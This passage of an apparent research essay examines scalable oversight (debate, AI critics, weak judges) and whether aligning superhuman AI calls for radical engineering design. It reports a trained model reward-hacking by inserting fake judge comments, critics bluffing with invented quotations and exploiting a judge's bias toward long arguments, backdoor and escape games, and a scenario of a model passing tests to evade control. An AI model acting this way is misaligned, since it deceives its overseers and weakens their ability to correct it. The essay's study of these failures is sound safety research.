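| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters' success in fooling them hardly changed |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw that a model has put in a program | 10.0% | Attackers improved faster than inspectors |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% | Monitors improved, escapers hardly did |

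These success rates assume that the overseer may work in stages, overseeing a slightly stronger model that then oversees a stronger one. Adding stages helps only up to a point, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in some game against opponents of the same general strength, and every point of general strength adds a point in the game. Against a system 400 points stronger, an overseer would win 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each stage would succeed 76% of the time and both would succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate models, the overall figure would fall to 52%. Engels and colleagues found that success rates dropped further for even stronger targets.

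The 51.7% for debate is far above the other figures but close to chance, since a judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time. The games are also rough stand-ins for real oversight. In Backdoor Code, for instance, people could often see the hidden flaws easily, and stronger models mainly got better at writing backdoors that worked, not at hiding them. The debate game assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

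### Human judges who start out wrong

Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate, and a persuasive system could exploit those beliefs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people checking an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. Once people could see the AI's answer, it was surprisingly hard to help them judge better. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on people with strong views about COVID-19. After the debates, they judged factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were correct 78.5% of the time.

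Carro and colleagues published a larger experiment, with 507 people, in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. In every condition, about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words. Before and after reading the debate, participants said which statement they believed.

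Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a consultant arguing for one statement, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below 50%, so a debate that left them all guessing would also have raised their accuracy. The debate percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, too few to clearly distinguish 57.6% from chance. The case for debate is stronger if one adds the people who read a debate before discussing it in groups, since 61.3% of judgments in the combined sample were correct.

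People's confidence was somewhat informative. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgments were that confident. Combining judges also helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. For comparison, a majority of three judges would be correct about 67% of the time if each judge were right 61.3% of the time and their errors were independent. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

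AI judges gained less. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that the larger models already had most of the facts, so the debates added little. Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem either. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched sides more often when they were right than when they were wrong, and seven copies were no more accurate than three.

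The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. The questions were hard only because people didn't know the subject, and anyone could have looked up the answers.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues did not use hidden texts. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, a copy of the same model, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the weaker model's verdicts against the known answers, giving equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

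Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five model pairs tested, though in one of these the gain was only 7 points with simpler instructions. It made no measurable difference in the other two pairs. The improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat it.

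In one of the successful pairs, a critic helped a judge that lacked ability, not just information. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, while the model it was judging, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%. But Flash could check a specific objection, such as that a proposed rule did not fit part of the puzzle. In programming, a critic could point to an input that would make the program fail.

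Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's opinion as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The group's later post *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026) adds mathematics problems and concludes that judges need a certain level of ability themselves to benefit from debate.

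Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, and the debaters' later speeches made no difference to the results. One reader of the forum post objected that this is closer to a grader with some extra support than to an adversarial debate. The objection bears on whether debate replaces the principle of RLHF. Debate extends that principle if the judge mainly benefits from a critic who points out something checkable, because the method is then assisted judging, as in recursive reward modeling. The case that competition has replaced the principle is stronger if the benefit depends on two opponents who adapt to each other.

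Arcadia Alignment's 2026 experiment *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* also favors the simpler description. In best-of-N optimization, a model writes several outputs and the researchers keep the one the judge scores highest. This imitates the pressure of training without changing the model's parameters. Optimizing the proposer this way made its solutions more accurate on programming, logic and mathematical tasks, but optimizing the critic as well had no measurable further effect. Additional rounds helped in some settings by making it harder for the proposer to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

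### Training with an opponent

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a way to train models, and experiments that only test finished models don't show whether it works for that purpose. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to debate could make judges more accurate, again with stories that the judge could see only through quotations. An earlier attempt had found no significant improvement.

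*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, reports the most informative test so far. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model in place of human evaluators. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that did not change during training. They knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement, so the training relied entirely on the judge's verdicts.

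In the comparison run, the model, called Alice in this role, wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether it was correct. Alice's reward was the share of favorable votes. Alice's accuracy rose for a while and then fell, even as its rewards kept rising. Alice had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained these comments, and the judge's own reasoning had become shorter and more superficial.

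In the debate run, the same model also played a critic, Bob, who read the solution and argued against it. If Alice received a reward of 0.75, Bob received 0.25. Alice did not develop the same tricks, the judge's verdicts remained about as informative as before, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. At best, Alice solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% in the run without Bob and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker (2.1 of 4.7 points).

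The gain of two percentage points is small. The stability matters more. With debate, accuracy depended much less on exactly when training stopped, and on a task with no known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's partiality to long arguments. In early trials with no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training without some such restriction will probably end with players exploiting the judge. The drawback is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work on easier problems, in which accuracy rose while the critic's misleading objections made the judge less reliable.

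Bob ended up behaving the same way whether the instructions asked for an honest broker who would confirm correct solutions or for the strongest case against Alice. In both versions, Bob looked for skipped steps and quibbled about the wording of problems. The reward overrode harmful instructions too. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, the model soon learned in training to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

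The researchers tested a wider gap by preventing the judge from reasoning at length. Bob then often bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without the extra round. Refuting a lie may be easier than telling one, as Irving and colleagues hoped, but only if the rules allow a reply.

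In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. Bob improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well. So Bob had more trouble convincing the judge of the truth than recognizing it, and a better debater won't necessarily solve that problem.

Competition was essential in this experiment, unlike in the best-of-N experiment. Training with a critic that did not learn along with Alice gave no better results than training with no critic. A fixed critic may be enough to help a judge assess solutions that already exist, but in training, Alice can learn to get past it. If later work confirms this, the same components would work as assisted judging for existing solutions and as a contest during training, and only the contest would be a good candidate for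 a new principle.

Prover-estimator debate has the best theoretical answer to arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, but there is less evidence about it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they call its first complete implementation with language models and reinforcement learning, and tested it on questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and still found misaligned incentives.

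### What a known answer leaves out

Every accuracy figure in these experiments depends on an answer that the researchers already had, whether from an exam, a story, a set of program tests or a mathematician. This is reasonable for a first test, and sandwiching is designed around it. But a method could pass all such tests and fail on questions with no answer key, and researchers would have trouble detecting the failure.

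The gap between judge and debater is also partly artificial. Researchers create it by hiding a text, setting a time limit, hiring people who don't know the subject or picking a weaker model. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems alone, and the model it trained never scored more than about nine points higher. The judge and the debaters were also all Gemini models that had learned from similar data. People overseeing a superhuman system would have much less in common with it, and might make kinds of mistakes that no Gemini model makes when judging another.

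Debate may also look more effective in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because a critic can often point to one wrong step and the final answer is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to recognize when the question involves value judgments or has no agreed answer. They call the transfer to such tasks the most critical open question. Arcadia Alignment likewise worries that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

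Researchers can still run debates on questions without a correct answer, but they have to measure something other than whether the judge gets the answer right. In earlier work that Carro and colleagues cite, AI debaters argued about subjective questions and were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their beliefs. This is encouraging if a model's beliefs tend to be true, but it does not help if the model is mistaken or if the most convincing position is the one people would like to hear.

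These cases matter most for alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* notes that, despite considerable effort, there has been very little progress on training models to do tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge badly. None of the experiments above had a judge decide whether a body of safety research justified releasing a model. The closest task was judging whether one solution to one problem was correct. An overall safety assessment would require a great many such decisions and a judgment of how they fit together.

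### Use by AI developers

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, though they acknowledged progress in limited settings. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), Syed, Ahmed and colleagues describe the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and think it is too early to rank oversight methods for AI agents in actual use.

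Whether there are counterexamples depends on what counts as a protocol. The best candidate is a model that helps human evaluators by criticizing outputs. OpenAI trained one, CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code, and announced in June 2024 that it was starting to integrate similar models into the process by which people rate outputs for RLHF. Elasky and colleagues cite this research as evidence that critiques help people find flaws, although critic models also report problems that don't exist. A critic that assists a human rater is the first step of recursive reward modeling, so if OpenAI finished the integration, a simple form of scalable oversight has been in production for some time. But the announcement described work in progress, and it doesn't contradict Bodkin and colleagues if by "protocol" they mean debate or several levels of assistance.

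AI feedback without people is much better documented, as in Anthropic's harmlessness training and OpenAI's checks against a written specification. Inside Anthropic, according to an adoption scale by the creator of its coding tool Claude Code, automatic reviews now check code that AI agents write, and people step in only when something unusual comes up. These systems save human time, but they aren't designed to help people settle questions they couldn't otherwise settle. As models do more of the checking, people may also find it harder to tell whether the checking is any good. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects write fewer comments per line of code than they used to.

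Developers have a commercial reason to adopt better oversight, whatever they think about safety. Any method that lets a weak evaluator give accurate rewards on hard tasks can also make a model more capable at those tasks, including those whose answers no program can check. Kenton and colleagues write that AI feedback could become a dominant method of post-training on tasks without known answers. Debate training could therefore become widely used because it makes models better at research or programming, before anyone knows whether it also makes them honest. In the Gemini experiment, the measured improvement was in the model's mathematics.

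## Whether the configuration stays the same, and at what level the change is radical

When Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model by debate, training against a critic changed its parameters but not its configuration, and it remained an ordinary language model. Premise 5 is that superhuman systems will also keep their configuration, however people come to align them.

Nobody seems to have written down a normal configuration for alignment, but InstructGPT, Constitutional AI and DeepSeek-R1 share an outline. A single network learns from text. It then writes outputs, an evaluator scores each one, and gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward model fitted to people's choices is common but optional. Developers disclose too little for outsiders to know how far they agree on the details, but the outline has lasted from InstructGPT in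 2022 to the Claude models of 2026.

### Parts of the device or tools in the workshop

Scalable oversight adds parts to this outline. Depending on the method, developers need trained assistants for the evaluator, a model that imitates how people split questions into smaller ones, or an opponent and rules for a debate. If a program can check the answers, developers also need someone to write it.

Most of what oversight methods add is used to make the model but is not part of the finished system, just as the lathe that cuts a clock's gears is not part of the clock. After training by debate or amplification, the model can answer questions by itself. Monitors, however, are part of the system in use. If Anthropic switched off the automatic reviews that check its AI agents' code, unreviewed code would get through.

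The contractors are also part of the system that trains the model, not the finished model, since none of them ranks anything when a user asks InstructGPT a question. Polanyi's definition of an operational principle requires an account of the device's own parts, so human judgment can only be the principle of the training system. Premise 2 is therefore about the training system, while premise 5, as worded, is about the models. The phrase "a change of principle alone" in the conclusion makes sense only if both premises are about the same device.

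The training system is the better choice. Vincenti separates design, which produces plans, from production, which turns the plans into a device, and from operation, which is the device's use. A clock's designer specifies its gears, but a language model's developers don't specify its parameters. They plan the training that sets the parameters, so most of what they design is the training system.

Premise 5 then has to mean that the training system keeps its configuration, which is harder to defend. In the Gemini experiment, the debate run used the same two models as the run without debate but connected them differently. Whether that counts as a new configuration depends on how much detail one includes in describing the system, as it did with Watt's condenser.

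### A familiar shape without its old reason

Premise 5 may not make sense in Vincenti's terms. He defined the normal configuration as the shape and arrangement "commonly agreed to best embody the operational principle" (quoted in Van Gorp and Van de Poel, *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, 2008). If engineers give up that principle, the shape may survive, but they had agreed only that it suited the old principle, so they no longer have that reason to call it normal.

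The induction cooktop kept the older cooktop's flat sheet of glass over a coil. In the older cooktop, the glass was there to pass heat from the coil to the pan. Glass also suits induction, but for a different reason: a magnetic field passes through it easily. Engineers had to establish this separately, and long experience with glass cooktops would not have helped if the field had not passed through.

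One reply is that Van Gorp and Van de Poel call a design normal if it matches previous designs. A configuration can match previous ones whether or not it is the best one for a new principle, so premise 5 is at least meaningful.

A better reply is that developers can have a separate reason for each part of a configuration. They start from a network trained on text because that training gives it most of its abilities, which would be true whatever evaluator they used. They fit a reward model because people are too slow to score every output. A program that checks mathematical answers is fast enough, so DeepSeek could leave the reward model out. Developers penalize a model for drifting from its starting point because it might otherwise exploit the evaluator's mistakes, and they would still need the penalty with a debate judge, which also makes mistakes. They would therefore still have good reasons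 to keep much of the configuration if they stopped relying on human judgment.

The reply rescues premise 5, but only a shape stays the same, and that gives no assurance that the design will work. The shape may not even be the whole configuration, because Van Gorp and Van de Poel include the materials, on the grounds that new materials often call for new knowledge and new tests. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) describe a carmaker whose engineers designed a hood in a new, stronger steel that allowed thinner panels. The engineers used traditional methods that had worked well with ordinary steel, though nobody knew quite why, and in tests the hood shook with the engine's vibrations.

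Developers know that RLHF works on today's models, but they cannot reliably predict how a model will generalize from it. A far more capable network with the same layout might therefore differ from today's models in more than scale, much as a new type of steel differs from a larger sheet of the old one.

### Levels of design

Vincenti also sorts design by level. The top level is project definition, where someone decides what the device is for. The lower levels are, in order, the overall design, the major components, the parts of those components, and highly specific problems such as the profile of a wing. A design can be radical at one level and normal at another. For example, the jet engine was a radical engine design, but the airplane kept its fixed wings and separate source of thrust.

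The table applies these levels to alignment, which Vincenti did not discuss, and supposes that debate replaces human rankings.

| Level | The airplane, with the turbojet | Alignment, with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall design | Fixed wings and separate propulsion, both kept | A pretrained network and post-training on scored outputs, both kept |
| Major component | The engine, with a new principle and a new arrangement | The evaluator, with a new arrangement and, by Arthur's test, a new principle |
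| Part of the component | The compressor, a known device that had to become much more efficient | The judge, a person or an ordinary language model with a new job |
| Specific problem | How to vaporize fuel without clogging the tubes | How long a critique may be |

A new evaluator can therefore be radical as a component and normal for the training system. But the table poses a problem for the argument's conclusion, because with debate there is no level at which the principle changes and the configuration stays the same. Both change at the level of the evaluator, and neither changes at the level of the training system if the principle there is that a competent judge scores outputs.

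Constitutional AI comes closer to changing only the principle. Bai and colleagues used a model instead of people to compare answers and kept most of the rest of the arrangement, which counts as a change of principle on the narrow formulation. The phrase "through a change of principle alone" would be accurate if an AI judge in the same position worked on tasks beyond human evaluation, but not if those tasks needed opponents, helpers or questions split into parts.

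### Old parts with new links

Classifying each level separately can hide changes in how the levels interact. According to Henderson and Clark, established aircraft makers knew they would have to learn about jet engines but did not understand how these engines would interact differently with the rest of the plane, and this helped Boeing become the industry's leader.

Henderson and Clark distinguish the core ideas behind a product's components from the links between the components. Modular innovation changes a core idea but not the links, as when a digital telephone dial replaces an analog one. Architectural innovation changes the links but keeps the core ideas. A portable fan would be an architectural innovation for a maker of large ceiling fans, because it still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but they affect one another in new ways in a small housing. An innovation is radical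 if it changes both the core ideas and the links, and incremental if it changes neither. They treat these differences as matters of degree.

Replacing the evaluator is a modular change if the evaluator affects the rest of training only through the score it gives each output. In most of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues could replace people with a program in this way. Debate looks more architectural. Language models, reinforcement learning and AI judges all existed before Kenton and colleagues combined them, and a critic that was not trained alongside the model brought no benefit. Linking these components also made the judge's bias toward long arguments a serious problem, because the critic was now rewarded for persuading that judge.

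Architectural changes are easy to underestimate because the parts look familiar. Henderson and Clark's main example is Kasper Instruments, which in 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners. These machines hold a patterned mask against a silicon wafer and shine light through the mask to print circuits. The contact can damage the mask, so a newer type, the proximity aligner, holds it slightly above the wafer.

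Contact and proximity aligners both have a mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer. In a contact aligner, it only separates them while they are moved into position, and its precision hardly matters, but in a proximity aligner it has to hold them exactly parallel, at an exact distance, while the light is on. Kasper sold a proximity aligner with a slightly modified version of its old mechanism. When customers complained, the company mostly blamed errors in processing the wafers, which it believed had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. Its engineers then examined Canon's much better machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own. By 1986, Canon had made 67% of all sales of proximity aligners and Kasper 8%.

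Kasper also had trouble with manufacturing and frequent changes of management, so the gap mechanism does not explain everything. Still, a developer could make a similar mistake by treating debate as RLHF with one more model. If results were poor, the developer would naturally suspect noisy verdicts, a familiar problem with human raters, when the cause might be the contest between the models.

### The case for continuity

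In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak assumes that future superhuman systems will largely be "scaled-up versions of our current models". He concludes that lessons from current models will apply to stronger ones, so people can develop and test safety methods now. For the same reason, he doubts that a method that shows no sign of working on current models will work later.

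Barak expects the solution to be many layers of defense, as in computer security, rather than a single brilliant idea. He compares the work to making air travel safer. Deaths per passenger-kilometer fell about a hundredfold in 50 years, halving roughly every seven and a half years. This looks like normal design, with each generation of engineers starting from something that already worked. Barak warns that the work on AI cannot take 50 years.

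His essay supports premise 5 more strongly as a claim about models than as a claim about whole systems. He thinks safety may require more computing power to monitor a model than to run it. Such a system would have a different configuration from a chatbot even if the network inside it were the same.

Barak's proposal also keeps a place for human judgment. He wants models to comply with a written specification, and to handle gaps in it as a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. He notes that language models are already fairly good at simulating people. No person would have to score the outputs, but what people find reasonable would remain the standard. That standard would do for questions of conduct, but it is less clear how it would help with a safety assessment that the jury could not follow. Barak also says that nobody yet knows how to achieve compliance that holds up against adversaries.

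### The missing brakes

The forum post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that continuity may not be enough. Its title refers to a chart by the AI researcher Chris Olah of how hard alignment might be, which puts the steam engine near the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had written that he does not expect developers to fail if they only need to train away faults that are easy to detect.

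The post replies with a historical example. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. No earlier steam device had needed brakes, because pumps stand still. In Vincenti's terms, steam power was by then a known way of doing work, and the new problem arose at the level of the whole vehicle.

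Cugnot could have added brakes afterward, but the developer in the post's scenario has no such chance. The developer aligns a model that is almost powerful enough to be catastrophic, fixes the faults it finds, and then scales up. The same methods fail on the larger model in ways that a little tinkering would have fixed. But the larger model is clever enough to pass the tests that exposed its predecessor's faults, and by the time anyone notices, people have lost control of it.

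A reader objected in the comments that progress will be more continuous than this. The reader argued that if current approaches work, a superintelligence will have an architecture similar to that of the systems just before it, and developers will have trained many of those systems first. They wrote that a new catastrophic problem could appear at any step, but that this does not make one likely at every step.

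That is a fair criticism, because the post describes how a disaster could happen without showing how probable it is. But a good safety record would not prove that the risk is low either. If each new generation of models had the same probability p of a fatal flaw that nobody catches, the probability of n safe generations would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 26%, ten safe generations in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a record of ten would rule out only values of p above roughly one in four. The assumption that p stays the same is also doubtful, since the post's scenario depends on models becoming able to fool the tests.

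Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, lists assumptions that engineers normally rely on and that may not hold for alignment. One is that they can put limits on the problem. Bridge designers know roughly what loads to expect, and most cryptography assumes an attacker with limited computing power, but nobody knows how capable an AI system might become. Another is that they can safely try again. Apollo engineers tested equipment until it broke, fixed it and tested it again, and Shimi credits this practice for much of the program's success.

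Shimi also wrote that researchers lacked direct access to the systems they worried about. That has become less true, because developers can now study systems that outperform people on some tasks. Continuity in the configuration helps most with access, but it does not make failure safer. A superhuman system with a familiar configuration could still be the first whose mistakes nobody can undo.

### Rules that lose their meaning

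Engineers working on a radical design cannot presume success, so they start with prototypes. Whittle's early combustion chambers could overheat and warp without endangering passengers. A developer who treats a new alignment method as a prototype should likewise not let much depend on it at first. A company working in a normal design tradition has better grounds for releasing the next version once it passes the usual tests.

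The usual tests may also give less guidance when a design is radical. Van Gorp and Van de Poel compared two normal design projects with two radical ones. The normal projects were a set of pipes and pressure vessels for chemical plants and an arched bridge in Amsterdam. The radical ones were a truck trailer made of composite materials and a family car weighing at most 400 kilograms, about a third of the usual weight. In the normal projects, engineers made most safety decisions by following laws, technical standards and the interpretations of certifying bodies. In the radical projects, they relied mainly on their own norms.

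Some existing rules no longer made sense for composites. Standards for metal structures refer to "the stress in the material", but a composite consists of different materials bonded together, each under a different stress. The phrase therefore has no single meaning, and engineers cannot apply the calculations that use it.

Human approval rates could lose their meaning in a similar way. The contractors' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 was evidence of quality because they could recognize better answers. On a task that humans can't evaluate, a developer could still measure an approval rate, but it might reflect only how persuasive the outputs were. A safety standard that required 85% approval would then be much less useful, even though it would be as easy to apply as before.

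The broad goals behind the rules usually stay the same. Dutch traffic law required every vehicle to have a driver, which made no sense for driverless vehicles, but the aim of safe traffic still applied. Likewise, people would still want a superhuman system to be honest and to stay within acceptable limits, but they would need new ways to tell whether it did.

Design teams can fill such gaps badly. The trailer's engineers, many of them trained in aerospace, took safety to mean that the structure would not fail. Nobody at the company had experience with traffic safety, so the engineers ignored the cyclists and pedestrians that a turning truck can run over. An alignment team could just as easily take safety to mean the absence of the faults it knows how to measure.

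Van Gorp and Van de Poel do not conclude that radical design is generally worse. The light car's designers rejected the standard European crash tests partly on moral grounds, because the tests favor heavy cars that protect the people inside. But Van Gorp and Van de Poel argue that the public loses a basis for trust when engineers replace socially approved rules with their own norms, and they suggest that designers should then consider perspectives from outside the team. They do not count a company's internal rules as part of the public framework. By that standard, even a careful decision by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an internal norm.

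### What developers would still know

Developers who needed a new evaluator would still know much more about their device than Whittle knew about his. They could reuse the methods for training networks on text and for fitting one model to another's verdicts. Some of the theory would also apply unchanged. The formula for how RLHF changes the probability of each output depends on the score r, but not on who or what assigned that score. Optimization would therefore amplify the biases of an AI judge or a debate just as it amplifies those of contractors.

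Researchers measured how often evaluators agree, how strong the penalty for drifting should be and when to stop training on tasks that somebody could check, so these measurements would be less useful for superhuman systems. Kasper's engineers also had good data. In five years they had reduced the smallest pattern their contact aligners could print from 15 microns to 5, but they learned little from this about how precise the gap in a proximity aligner had to be.

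Some of developers' practical experience would carry over. They know that models exploit weaknesses in whatever scores them, and would expect them to do the same to a new evaluator. Developers often discover such exploits by reading outputs and noticing that a high-scoring answer is bad. On a task that humans can't evaluate, they would know what kind of fault to look for but might not recognize it.
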